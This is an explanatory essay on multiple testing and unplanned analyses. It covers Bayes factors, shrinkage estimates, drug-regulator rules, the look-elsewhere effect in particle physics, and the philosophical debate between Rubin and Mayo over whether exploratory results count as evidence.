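Unreported data can also make a result misleading. Dienes invents six studies on whether subtle references to "closing" make customers close a sale faster. Five find nothing. In the sixth, the salesperson makes gestures like closing a door, and customers agree 10 seconds sooner, with a standard error of 5 seconds. Dienes assumes, from earlier work, that real effects of this type are around 15 seconds, and gets a Bayes factor of 3.72 in favour of an effect. But all six studies were meant to test the general theory that references to closing speed up sales, and for that theory the combined data give a Bayes factor of 0.30, or about 3 to 1 against. A researcher might be tempted to publish only the sixth study and explain that gestures work better than words, but a Bayesian analysis of that study alone would mislead readers as much as a p-value would.

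A researcher can also cheat by using the data twice. If the librarian changes her hypothesis to a gap of *exactly* 15 points, the Bayes factor rises from 5 to about 9.5. She has now used the forms both to choose the prediction and to test it. Dienes allows her to test the exact hypothesis, but not to present the result as support for the general one. The exact hypothesis also needs a much lower prior, because she could have written a similar one for 14 points or 16.

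Dienes imagines ten equally defensible ways of analysing a data set, nine of which support the null hypothesis. A researcher who picks the tenth because she likes the answer misrepresents the data, whether she reports a Bayes factor or a p-value. If she had chosen without knowing the results, she would have had a 90% chance of picking one of the nine. She might still have preregistered the tenth by bad luck, so Dienes also wants researchers to share their data.

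Bayesians and users of p-values really do part company over repeated testing during data collection. In one of Dienes's simulations with no real effect, a researcher who tested exactly 100 people got a Bayes factor above 3 about 1% of the time. When she checked after every person and stopped as soon as the factor went above 3 or below 1/3, she got a factor above 3 in 14% of runs. Dienes accepts that the false-positive rate rose and denies that this weakens the evidence. When the effect was real and large, the same procedure gave a factor above 3 in 97% of runs. If such effects and null effects were equally common, about 87% of the results above 3 would be correct, which is better than the 3 to 1 that the number promises. Someone who wants to limit how often researchers announce false effects will still worry about the 14%. (Whether timing should count for anything beyond all this is a separate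 dispute.)

### Shrinking the estimate

Everything so far assumes that a hypothesis is either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces this assumption to the way doctors interpret diagnostic tests. The assumption fits many questions poorly. Commuters and residents are surely not *exactly* equally satisfied, and the librarian wants to know how big the difference is.

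Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, suggest adjusting the estimates themselves. Corrections for multiple testing leave each estimate where it is and make the test stricter or the interval wider. Gelman and colleagues instead fit a multilevel model, which assumes that the true effects in different groups are spread around a common average, and which pulls each group's estimate towards that average. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling. In the simplest case,

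shrunken estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (raw estimate − average),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between groups and SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate.

Suppose that a treatment does nothing on average, but one subgroup shows an effect of 8 points with a standard error of 4. Taken alone, this result is just significant, at two standard errors from zero. If true effects vary between subgroups with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate should be multiplied by 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, which shrinks it to 1.6. The uncertainty shrinks proportionally less, from 4 to about 1.8, so the effect is now only 0.9 standard errors from zero. If true effects instead varied with a standard deviation of 8, the multiplier would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 6.4.

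The discount depends on how noisy the estimate is and how much groups of this kind usually differ. Discounting also reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking out the largest gap, whereas a stricter cut-off makes that exaggeration worse.

A well-known example of multilevel modelling uses experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test, in eight high schools. The estimated effect ranged from a gain of 28 points in the best school, with a standard error of 15, to a loss of 3 in the worst. The differences between schools were no bigger than chance would produce, so the multilevel model pulled these two estimates close together, to gains of 11 and 6 points. Gelman and colleagues also simulated 1,000 repetitions in which the schools truly differed a little. Ordinary comparisons between pairs of schools produced at least one significant difference in 47% of repetitions,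 and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With the multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%.

Shrinkage can support more confident claims than the standard correction, as it did when Gelman and colleagues used a multilevel model to compare average maths scores across US states, which clearly differ. But the method needs the results for all the groups, because τ is estimated from how much they vary. If a librarian reports only the result for commuters, a reader can't estimate τ. The method also relies on the groups being comparable. If one really is unlike the others, the model will pull its estimate too far towards theirs.

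### What drug regulators allow

When drug regulators decide whether a company may sell a drug, they restrict what an exploratory result can support. Their shared guideline is *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), which the US Food and Drug Administration published as part of an agreement to harmonise standards with Europe and Japan. Before a confirmatory trial begins, the company states its hypotheses, normally chooses one main outcome, and sets out the main features of the analysis in a protocol. Exploratory trials can be more flexible, and researchers may choose what to test after seeing the data. Such trials "cannot be the basis of the formal proof of efficacy", though they can add to the overall body of evidence.

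Under E9, only the analyses envisaged in the protocol count as confirmatory, so one trial usually contains both confirmatory and exploratory analyses. Companies may amend the plan after inspecting the data as long as nobody yet knows which patients received which treatment. This rule is sensible because someone who can't see which group did better can't steer the analysis towards a benefit.

E9 is particularly strict about subgroups. A regulator is unlikely to accept a conclusion that rests only on subgroup analyses the protocol did not plan, including a conclusion that a drug does *not* work. This would apply to the apparent failure of aspirin in ISIS-2 patients born under Libra or Gemini. The guideline is looser about safety. It treats the study of side effects in early trials as mostly exploratory, and later trials as a chance to look for new side effects even though they usually lack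 the power to detect them.

A rule like this avoids having to estimate prior odds or bias, which a company would have a strong incentive to estimate in its own favour. But it discards information by treating a striking subgroup result the same as a weak one. Regulators have become more open to shrinkage, which uses that information. In an explanation of subgroup analysis, the FDA notes that some of the estimates from many subgroups will be random highs and others random lows, and it presents multilevel models as a remedy. In January 2026 the agency issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods. HLC's *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* reports that the guidance extends to confirmatory trials. Healthcare Economist (2026) lists shrinkage of subgroup estimates among the uses of these methods, with a cardiovascular trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide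 as an example.

### What particle physicists calculate

Particle physicists look for new particles by plotting how many collisions produced debris of each total mass. A new particle would show up as a bump on an otherwise smooth curve. If no theory predicts its mass, physicists have to search the whole curve, and small bumps appear everywhere by chance. They can often quantify the problem this searching creates.

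Physicists measure the significance of a bump in their data in standard deviations, or sigma. Chance alone produces an excess of at least 3 sigma at a given point about 1 time in 740, and one of at least 5 sigma about 1 time in 3.5 million. The *local* p-value is the probability that chance would produce a bump at least as significant as the observed one at the mass where it appeared. The *global* p-value is the probability that chance would produce one anywhere in the range searched. Physicists call the difference between the two the look-elsewhere effect, and the ratio of the global to the local p-value the trial factor.

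In 2015, the ATLAS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider saw more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of around 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. CMS, the other large experiment, saw a moderate excess around the same mass. At its strongest, the ATLAS excess had a local significance of 3.9 sigma. ATLAS's *High-mass di-photon resonances* (2016) puts the chance of that at about 1 in 10,000. But the physicists had searched masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and a range of widths for the excess. Over the whole search, the significance was 2.1 sigma, or about 1 in 50.

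The ATLAS team got the global figure by simulating many experiments with no new particle, as *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV (2016)* explains. They searched each one in the same way as the real data and checked how often the most significant bump was at least as significant as theirs. The librarian could similarly shuffle the satisfied and dissatisfied answers at random among her 200 students, run all twenty comparisons, note the smallest p-value, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the divisions were independent, about half of the shuffled surveys would contain a p-value as small as her 0.034, which is a trial factor of about 15. If they overlapped, the shuffling would allow for that.

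Simulation takes a lot of computation for very rare bumps. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, need only about a hundred simulated experiments. They count how often the curve of the test statistic rises above a low level and extrapolate from there. They also show that the trial factor grows in proportion to the local significance. In their example, the range searched was equivalent to about 5.6 independent places to look, and a 4 sigma bump would have a trial factor of about 29, which reduces its significance to about 3.1 sigma. This fits the rule of thumb in *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) that a global significance of 3 sigma usually requires a local significance of about 4 sigma. Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, connect the correction with the Bayesian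 account by deriving a test statistic that physicists can interpret as a global p-value.

The 750 GeV bump had only modest global significance, yet Commissariat (2016) reports in *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* that physicists posted some 500 papers trying to explain it. By August 2016, ATLAS had collected four times as much new data and found no large excess at 750 GeV. The CMS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, found nothing there either. Its largest new bump was at 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma and a global significance below 1 sigma.

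A global p-value corrects only for the alternatives that somebody has counted. In *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2*, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the ATLAS data with a more flexible formula for the smooth curve under the bump, and the local significance dropped from 3.9 sigma to 2. They argued that the ATLAS formula followed the plentiful data at low masses and fitted badly near 750 GeV. The ATLAS team had tested whether their data needed a more complicated formula and found that they did not. Both analyses were defensible, and the choice between them changed the significance as much as correcting for the search across the whole mass range did.

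Physicists also have to decide how much searching to correct for. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) point out that a graduate student may count only the range of her own search, while the head of the experiment could count hundreds of searches by colleagues and so may not find the same bump surprising. The convention is to correct for the analyst's own search range. Grosso and colleagues insist that she state that range so that readers can judge whether the correction is enough for them.

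The customary 5 sigma threshold for a discovery is meant to cover the rest. Grosso and colleagues trace it to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance would produce several 4 sigma bumps every year but a 5 sigma bump only about every 35 years. Rosenfeld advised experimenters to treat anything much smaller as "only a call for a repeat of the experiment". His colleagues also had good reason to doubt their ability to judge bumps by eye. One of them wrote a program that hid a real plot among a hundred simulated ones with no bump in them, and the first experimenter to try it picked out two of the simulated plots as significant and dismissed his own.

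Physicists still usually apply the 5 sigma threshold to the local significance. Grosso and colleagues would apply it to the global significance, which corrects for the range each search covers, so that the full margin remains for whatever can't be counted. They accept a lower threshold when established theory already predicts the effect, as with the production of Higgs bosons in pairs. In that case there is generally only one place to look, and physicists often accept 3 sigma as evidence. Grosso and colleagues describe this as a Bayesian judgement about how plausible the effect was beforehand, although physicists express it in sigmas.

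## Is it a mistake to discount a result because it was not planned?

Some methodologists think a p-value from an unplanned analysis has no evidential meaning. Others, especially the psychologist Mark Rubin, argue that being unplanned does not by itself weaken a result. They think readers should judge the hypothesis and the reasoning behind it, not whether the researcher thought of it before or after seeing the results.

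### The case against unplanned tests

The strict view goes back at least to de Groot's *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research*, published in Dutch in 1956 and translated by Wagenmakers and colleagues in 2014. De Groot allowed researchers to run statistical tests in exploratory work, as long as they realised that these tests "do not have evidential impact". A researcher who explores tries one thing after another and keeps whatever looks interesting, so he picks up chance patterns along with real ones.

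De Groot used a die to explain the problem. One roll has a one in six chance of showing a six, but ten rolls have an 84% chance of showing at least one. If someone shows you a six and you don't know how many times they rolled, you can't say how surprising it is.

A researcher who runs twenty known tests can correct for them by dividing alpha by twenty. In their notes to the translation of de Groot's 1956 paper, Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that an exploring researcher has no number to divide by, because nobody has determined how many tests he ran or would have run. De Groot's remedy was to formulate the hypotheses precisely and register the details of the test in advance.

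Busato (2024) quotes De Groot as saying that the word "exploratory" is too often a euphemism, used when researchers set out to verify something, execute the project poorly, and then present it as exploration to cover the shortcomings. De Groot thought exploratory research was virtually useless unless somebody followed it up with a precise hypothesis and a test.

Nosek and Lakens wrote in 2014 that p-values from exploratory work "lose their meaning" because nobody can tell how far the search has raised the false-positive rate. In a 2016 online comment, Wagenmakers called preregistration "the price one pays for being allowed anywhere near a statistical test". Taken literally, this would make most p-values in the psychological literature uninterpretable. A Discover columnist considered the corresponding rule, "no preregistration, no p-values", but rejected it as impractical and suggested instead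 that researchers give exploratory p-values a different name. The columnist also disliked that the same analysis of the same data could be exploratory or confirmatory depending on what the researcher had in mind.

### Error rates for single hypotheses

Rubin (2017), in *Do p Values Lose Their Meaning in Exploratory Analyses?*, argues that p values keep their meaning in unplanned tests, though he accepts that researchers should report which tests were planned and that preregistration is useful. The opposing view assumes that the relevant error rate covers every hypothesis a researcher tests in a study. Rubin, following the communication researcher Masaki Matsunaga, thinks it covers only the tests of one hypothesis.

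Suppose a researcher tests whether men are more prejudiced than women, and also whether men have higher self-esteem. Each null hypothesis is tested once, with a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected if it is true, and running the other test does not change that chance. Rubin compares this to buying 100 lottery tickets. The buyer is more likely to win than someone with one ticket, but each of her tickets has the same chance of winning as that person's ticket.

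On this account, a correction is necessary when several tests give the researcher several chances to reject the *same* hypothesis. If he measures prejudice in five ways and will conclude that men are more prejudiced if any of the five measures shows it, he should lower alpha from 0.05 to 0.01. If he requires all five to show it, he needs no correction, because he has only one chance to reject the hypothesis. A reader can check this without a preregistration by counting the measures, provided the researcher lists everything he measured, so the number of tests that de Groot treated as unknown can often be known.

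Rubin also argues against the idea of a study-wide error rate, since there is no principled reason to limit the family of tests to those in one study. The number of tests in a single analysis is usually known even in exploratory work, while the number a researcher will run in her career is unknown even if the tests are preregistered. The strict view needs a family that is just large enough to undermine exploratory p-values but small enough to leave the planned ones intact. Researchers also rarely have a theory about the hypothesis that a study-wide error rate refers to, such as that self-esteem does not differ by gender, age, ethnicity or social class.

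The librarian's test of commuters therefore had a 5% false-positive rate however many other groups she tested. The chance of at least one false positive in twenty tests is 64%, but Rubin's *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) points out that this is not the chance of wrongly rejecting a specific hypothesis. In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023), he adds that a researcher who wants to make a claim about the whole set must say which tests belong to it, and can then correct for them.

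This answer is right about the arithmetic, but it lets the librarian choose her claim after she has seen the forms. If she claims that "some group of students is unhappy with the opening hours", she had twenty chances to be right, and Rubin's own rule requires a correction. The rule requires no correction if she claims that "commuters are unhappy with the opening hours", because she had only one chance to be right.

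Rubin considers a similar move, in which the prejudice researcher splits his hypothesis into five to avoid the correction. He thinks it would fail because the researcher would need a separate theoretical reason for each of the five measures. But the librarian needs a reason only for the one comparison that worked, and she has found one in the late classes.

### When readers see only the winning ticket

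If 1,000 librarians each run twenty independent comparisons where no real differences exist, about 1,000 of their 20,000 tests will be significant, which is the 5% error rate that Rubin insists on. If each librarian reports only her best significant result, readers will see about 642 reports, all false positives. If each had planned and run a single test, readers would see about 50. The error rate per test is the same in both cases, but readers can't use it because they never see the 19,000 tests that found nothing.

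Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, considers a case in which officials test 20 athletes for illicit drugs and announce only the one positive result. He writes that hunting for that result does not change the test's capacity to avoid an error about the athlete who tested positive.

Bayes' theorem confirms that he has a point. Suppose one athlete in 20 takes drugs, and the drug test has the 80% power and 5% alpha of the earlier examples. An athlete who tests positive then has a 46% chance of being guilty, whether the officials tested only her or the whole team, as long as they name everyone who tests positive. If they had tested her because of a tip-off that made guilt as likely as innocence, the chance would be 94%. Officials who tested everyone probably had no particular reason to suspect her, and a reader can infer this from hearing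 about the other nineteen tests. A reader who hears only about the positive result may well assume there was a tip-off.

The comparison also relies on each athlete taking the test once. If officials retested the same athlete until she failed, the positive result would mean very little. Much of the flexibility in research resembles this retesting. In Rubin's main example, a researcher compares two groups and gets p = 0.061. He then removes one outlier, gets p = 0.032, and reports only the second result.

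In 2017 Rubin would have counted these as two tests of one hypothesis. A rule such as "exclude extreme values if there are any" led, he thought then, to different tests in different samples and so to a higher error rate, and a researcher who hid the failed test would give a false impression that he needed no correction. By 2026 his position is stricter. He now says that the analysis with the outlier and the analysis without it test two different *statistical* hypotheses, even if both address the same substantive question. The researcher has reported an inference about only one of them, and for that one the 5% is correct. The 9.75% that critics calculate for the pair belongs to a claim he never made. (It is in any case an upper limit, since two analyses that differ by one person are almost the same analysis.)

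Even if one accepts this, the 5% may be of little use to readers. In the Beatles experiment, Simmons and colleagues obtained p = 0.040 for the claim that a song had changed people's ages. On Rubin's account, the p-value correctly describes what chance would produce under one particular model, and the only mistake is in the conclusion about the song, which is the part readers care about.

Rubin accepts that hidden results can mislead readers about a *substantive* claim. In his example, taken from a comic strip, a researcher announces that jelly beans cause acne because green ones gave a significant result, without mentioning that tests of 19 other colours found nothing significant. If those 19 tests had high power, they are evidence that jelly beans do not cause acne, and hiding them biases the conclusion. If they had low power, Rubin argues, they are not evidence either way unless somebody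 combines them in a meta-analysis, so leaving them out does no harm.

The low-power case doesn't work out as he suggests. Suppose that either all the jelly bean colours cause acne or none do, and that each test has only 18% power. The green result alone favours an effect by 0.18 / 0.05, or 3.6 to 1. Each of the 19 non-significant results favours no effect by only 0.95 to 0.82, but all twenty results together favour no effect by about 4.5 to 1, so a reader who sees only the green result would be misled.

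Rubin expects critical readers to ask why the researcher tested only green jelly beans. In a footnote, though, he notes that a researcher could avoid the question by leaving the colour out of the report.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science had argued for two centuries about whether it matters if a hypothesis came before or after the result. In their terms, a theory *predicts* a result that nobody had verified when its author constructed the theory, and *accommodates* a result that was already known. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens and William Whewell among those who thought a theory gains more support from results it predicts than from results it accommodates. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes disagreed.

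Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict something surprising by chance, and so must be true. Mill replied that successful predictions were well suited to "impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not make much of them. Keynes, in 1921, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why people believed in it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other ground for it. That ground adds weight to the hypothesis, and the date does not. A mere guess that happens to come first gains nothing from coming first. (Dienes's argument that timing stands in for prior plausibility is close to this.)

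People who think prediction has no value in itself can still treat it as a sign of something that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls this *weak predictivism*, as opposed to the *strong* view that prediction is better in itself, and describes a thought experiment of Maher's that shows its appeal. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and the first 99 tosses match. Both now have the same theory and the same 99 results that agree with it, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of correctly guessing 99 tosses of a fair coin is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has some reliable method.

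Knowing that a prediction was made in advance is of limited use to a reader who sees only the successful one and doesn't know how many others there were. If 1,024 people each write down a different sequence of ten coin tosses, covering every possibility, one of them is certain to be right. His success doesn't help us predict the eleventh toss, even though he wrote his sequence down first.

Data can support a hypothesis that was built to fit them. Some philosophers have gone to the other extreme and held that a theory gets no support from data its author built it to fit, but Colin Howson, a philosopher of probability, refuted this with an example. Suppose you draw many tickets from an urn of black and white ones, putting each back, and propose that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as the share you drew. You built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it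 very well. The librarian does the same when she estimates from 100 forms that roughly 45% of commuters are satisfied. In both cases, the sampling model was set beforehand and the data were used only to estimate a number.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose the hypothesis that accommodation is a defective method only when the researcher does nothing to guard against overfitting. A model *overfits* when it follows the accidents of a particular sample as well as the lasting pattern. If the librarian allowed a separate effect for every combination of age, subject, year and job, her model could fit this year's 200 forms almost perfectly and next year's badly. One guard is to test the model's predictions on data that were not used to build it. Choosing a simple model or shrinking the estimates may also work.

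### Two routes to support from an unplanned test

Once philosophers stopped requiring that a result be new, they needed another way to decide when it supports a hypothesis. The physicist and philosopher Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that Einstein's theory of relativity deserved credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit, although astronomers already knew of it, because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory. Philosophers now usually call this *use novelty*. A result is use-novel for a hypothesis if nobody built the hypothesis to fit it, whether or not anyone already knew about the result.

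Early versions of this idea made the evidence depend on what the theorist had in mind, and many philosophers objected that her hopes and intentions are irrelevant to the standing of her theory. Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, avoid the problem by looking only at the written rationale. A result can support a hypothesis as long as the rationale doesn't already use it as a reason for that hypothesis. They describe two ways an unplanned test can meet this condition.

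A researcher can let one result suggest a hypothesis and then test it with a different result in the same data. For example, a librarian notices in survey forms that commuters are less satisfied than residents, and guesses that late classes are the cause. If she is right, commuters with evening classes should be less satisfied than commuters with morning classes, which she can check if the forms include class times. The gap between commuters and residents suggested the hypothesis, so it can't also be used to test it, but the comparison among commuters can.

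The other way is to deduce the hypothesis from knowledge that existed beforehand, even if the result prompted the researcher to look for that knowledge. After noticing the gap, the librarian might find published work implying that students who travel to campus value late opening more. Rubin and Donkin say the gap can support the hypothesis as long as no part of her deduction relies on the gap itself.

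Both routes have a weakness. In the first, Rubin and Donkin treat results from different tests as independent, but different tests can share the same chance errors. In Kriegeskorte and colleagues' simulated brain scans, for example, the readings that had helped to select the voxels also entered the second test. The librarian's check among commuters is safer, because their overall average gives little information about which of them are unhappiest. Had she checked instead whether commuters were also dissatisfied with the weekend hours, the same unhappy students would probably have produced both results.

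In the second route, the researcher searches the literature after she knows what she needs to find. If residents had been the dissatisfied group, she might have found work showing that students who live near a library rely on it more. Rubin and Donkin accept that a researcher can nearly always construct a theory that fits. They think this matters little, because readers also compare the explanation with its rivals for plausibility, simplicity and consistency with other knowledge, and judge it poorly if it would have fitted any result.

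Rubin and Donkin go on to claim six advantages for unplanned tests.

- A researcher who has publicly committed herself to a plan may cling to it when another analysis would be better.
- Someone who can fit the hypothesis to the data has less motive to fake the data to fit the hypothesis.
- Readers can mistake a lucky guess about, say, the size of an effect for a success of the theory behind it. Nobody is impressed by a guess made after the result.
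- Unplanned tests suit studies in which something has gone wrong. In their example, a researcher plans to measure self-esteem with five questions, discovers that she has worded one of them badly, and gets opposite answers with and without it. The unplanned analysis of the four good questions is the better one.
- Further tests may reveal an explanation that nobody had considered. A study of awe as a source of interest in science supported its preregistered model, but the exploratory results suggested that awe might work simply because it is a positive emotion.
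- Peer reviewers can propose extra analyses once they have seen the results.

The first three points concern biases, and the evidence for them is thin. Rubin and Donkin acknowledge that the research on commitment did not study scientists, and that they cannot estimate how much lucky guesses mislead readers. The other three points are more convincing, but they support adding unplanned tests to planned ones, which advocates of preregistration have always allowed. The example of the badly worded question comes closest to a case where an unplanned result should overrule a planned one. It is persuasive because the decision to drop the question depended on how consistent the answers were, not on which sex scored higher.

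Rubin and Donkin claim only that particular unplanned tests can be more compelling than planned ones, not that unplanned tests typically are.

### Flexible theories

Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, think the debate over exploratory and confirmatory research has distracted psychologists from their real problem. In their view, a good theory is hard to vary. It explains what it should, agrees with other good theories, and can't easily be adapted to explain something else. They blame psychology's failed replications on an abundance of flexible theories, not on a failure to separate the two kinds of research, and they recommend that psychologists criticize theories more through argument.

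Planning does little for a theory flexible enough to explain several different results. Gelman and Loken's imagined researcher could have explained an effect found only in men or one found only in women. If she preregistered the prediction about men and was right, her theory would be no better than if she had preregistered the prediction about women. But a flexible theory also lets a researcher present a chance result as a finding, so the problems of loose theory and lack of planning overlap. When a theory is loose, a plan at least stops the researcher from choosing whichever version fits the data.

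Statisticians have raised related doubts. Rubin and Donkin cite Devezer and colleagues (2021), who argue that using the same data twice is not necessarily a mistake. Rubin (2024) notes in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* that neither statisticians nor philosophers have agreed on a formal definition of the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research. Feest and Devezer (2025) conclude from this work that the case against HARKing is less clear-cut than methodologists usually assume.

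### Severity

The most developed reply to Rubin comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In her account, a hypothesis has passed a *severe* test if it would very probably have failed, or done less well, had it been false. Building on this idea, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that the purpose of preregistration is to let other people evaluate how severe a test was.

If there is no real gap and the librarian planned one comparison, she had a 95% chance of finding nothing. If she made twenty comparisons and reported the best, she had only a 36% chance of finding nothing, so a claim about some group was likely to emerge whether or not it was true. The 5% error rate applies to a single planned comparison, which is not what the librarian did. Mayo concludes that the claim about commuters has hardly been tested.

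Mayo accepts some decisions that researchers make after seeing the data. With the statistician David Cox, she considers a researcher who planned to analyse a measurement but analysed its logarithm instead. He has to correct for the choice if he switched because the logarithm gave a smaller p-value, but not if he switched because it better satisfied the assumptions of the test.

Rubin asks what happens when both are true. The correction then depends on the researcher's private motive, which no reader can observe. He prefers Karl Popper's idea of severity, which is the ratio

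p(e, hb) / p(e, b),

where the numerator is the probability of the evidence *e* given the hypothesis *h* together with background knowledge *b*, and the denominator is its probability given the background knowledge alone. If a gap like the librarian's has a probability of 80% under her hypothesis and 5% without it, the ratio is 16. Nothing in the formula refers to how she came upon the hypothesis. Popper also wanted the evidence to be improbable on background knowledge, and the hypothesis to compete with an accepted rival that predicts something else. Scientists can judge both by public discussion, without a record of anyone's plans.

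But the formula gives a different answer if we describe the evidence as "the search turned up a significant gap for some group". Background knowledge alone gives that evidence a probability of 64%. Since no hypothesis can raise the probability above 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. Popper's measure doesn't specify which description to use, so it doesn't settle whether the search matters.

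Rubin also argues that, even if we accept Mayo's approach, the true error rate of a flexible preregistered plan is unknown, just as de Groot said of exploration. Advocates of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison" and let researchers depart from it for good reasons, such as switching to a version of the t-test that allows for unequal spread when the groups turn out to have it. If the study were repeated many times, different samples would call for different departures, and nobody knows how many.

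Rubin shows here that the false positive rate is unknown, but it is not necessarily large. A researcher who changes her test because of unequal spread is not choosing the result she likes, and the effect on false positives will usually be small. The plan also lets readers see that she changed the test and ask whether the change could have helped her get the result she wanted. How often researchers follow their plans, and how often they disclose departures from them, are empirical questions.

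### What readers can check

Rubin and Donkin say that readers don't need to know when a researcher thought of a hypothesis, since they can read the rationale and see whether the result is part of it. Their example is Kriegeskorte and colleagues' review of brain-imaging papers. The review shows that such checking is possible, but the reviewers could not tell in every case, and they were only trying to establish which scans the researchers had used for which step. It's harder to find out whether a researcher looked at nineteen other groups, or read four theories before choosing the one that fitted, because a written rationale need not mention either.

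How much this matters depends on what the reader knows. Someone who knows about the late classes can judge the explanation on its merits, but other readers have to take the librarian's word for how naturally the prediction follows. A dated plan is informative to those readers because a researcher who commits to one prediction out of twenty probably has a reason for choosing it.

### Where the two sides really differ

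Few philosophers in this debate defend de Groot's strict view that unplanned tests have no evidential value. Mayo's definition of severity applies to hypotheses that are "not necessarily predesignated". She and Rubin both accept that a researcher's biases can influence the choice of test without making the test invalid, and Rubin accepts that hiding relevant failures can mislead.

Mayo and Rubin disagree about whether the search for a hypothesis is part of the test of it. Mayo counts everything the researcher did, or would have done, on the way to her claim as part of the test, while Rubin counts only what she reports. Mayo and Cox trace this disagreement back to the dispute over prediction. Those who see evidence as a logical relation between data and hypothesis, like Mill and Keynes, say that how a hypothesis was selected makes no difference, while those closer to Whewell say that it does.

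This leads to a disagreement about how to protect readers from misleading claims. Lakens and Wagenmakers want a public record of the plan so that readers can see what the researcher tried. Rubin, Donkin and Szollosi rely on other scientists to criticize weak explanations and ask about unreported tests. Their approach works where readers know the subject well enough to think of the missing tests and the researcher answers truthfully.

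## What should an exploratory study report so that readers can weigh it?

Readers can infer from the word "exploratory" that the researcher did not fix an analysis in advance, but not how many comparisons she made or why she reported the one she did. Feest and Devezer (2026), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why It Matters)*, argue that the label can even excuse bad practice.

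Feest and Devezer criticize the 2012 rule of Wagenmakers and colleagues, which allows researchers to run otherwise invalid tests as long as they label them exploratory. They see no reason to think that misusing a statistical procedure reliably leads to good hypotheses, even when the researcher labels it exploratory. They also object that the rule lets researchers report only the results they like. The librarian could write "in an exploratory analysis, commuters were less satisfied (p = 0.034)", leave out the other nineteen comparisons, and still follow the rule.

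Wagenmakers and colleagues did not recommend hiding results, but their rule permits it. The rule sets a demanding standard for planned analyses and requires only that other analyses be labeled exploratory.

### Exploration as mapping

Feest and Devezer think exploration should have its own standard, and that scientists should aim at a "carefully planned, systematic mapping of unknown spaces". Drawing on philosophers' studies of laboratory work, they describe a researcher who works where it is still unclear which concepts apply. She varies the conditions of an experiment, or the settings of a model, and records how the outcome changes. She also states her starting assumptions so that others can question them.

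The librarian would begin this work before she had any forms. "Satisfied with the opening hours" might refer to weekday evenings, weekends or exam weeks, so she would ask about each at several points in the year. She would also ask when students' classes end. Feest and Devezer point out that data collected to test one hypothesis limit what anyone can find in them later, and may be of little relevance if the hypothesis was poor.

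They describe a process that runs through many projects, so their standard is hard to apply to a single article. A single article can at least state which possibilities the researcher searched. In *Means to valuable exploration II*, Höfler, McDonald and colleagues (2023) use the term *exploratory search-space* for the patterns a researcher examines out of all those she could examine. In their example, six of 200 possible associations are worth finding. A narrow search covers 26 associations and includes four of the six. A wider one covers 50 and includes five, so it gains one real pattern but adds 23 opportunities for a false alarm.

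Readers can also use the size of the search space to estimate how many false alarms to expect. Höfler and colleagues note that if a researcher tested 200 associations and none were real, about 10 would still be significant at the 0.05 level.

### Which patterns deserve attention

A thorough search turns up many accidental patterns. In *The Philosophy of Exploratory Data Analysis*, the statistician I. J. Good (1983) coined the word "kinkus" for a pattern with a negligible chance of being even partly explainable, and he wanted analysts to look for other kinds of pattern. Aspirin's apparent failure in patients born under Libra or Gemini is a kinkus, because no plausible mechanism connects star signs to the drug.

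Good required only that the analyst judge that an explanation probably exists, even if she doesn't have one yet. *Exploratory Analysis and the Expected Value of Experimentation*, by the philosopher Colin Klein (2023), describes a case where this matters. The physicist Lord Rayleigh measured the density of nitrogen and got different values depending on whether he had obtained the gas from air or from other sources. A dot plot of these measurements in Tukey's 1977 book shows two groups, too clearly separated to ignore, but doesn't suggest any particular hypothesis. The gas from air turned out to contain a then-undiscovered element, argon.

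Good's condition excludes little, since people easily think of explanations. Aspirin's apparent failure in diabetics would probably have met it. Feest and Devezer add that a researcher who starts with too firm an explanation will be unable to change her mind when the data contradict it.

Klein proposes that exploration should aim to find out whether a hypothesis is worth testing, rather than whether it is true. He imagines a detective with two murder suspects, Tony and Louie, and only enough money to tap one phone. An informant knows nothing about the murder but reports that Louie brags about his crimes and Tony never talks. The detective should probably tap Louie's phone, even if Tony is the stronger suspect, because that tap is more likely to produce an answer.

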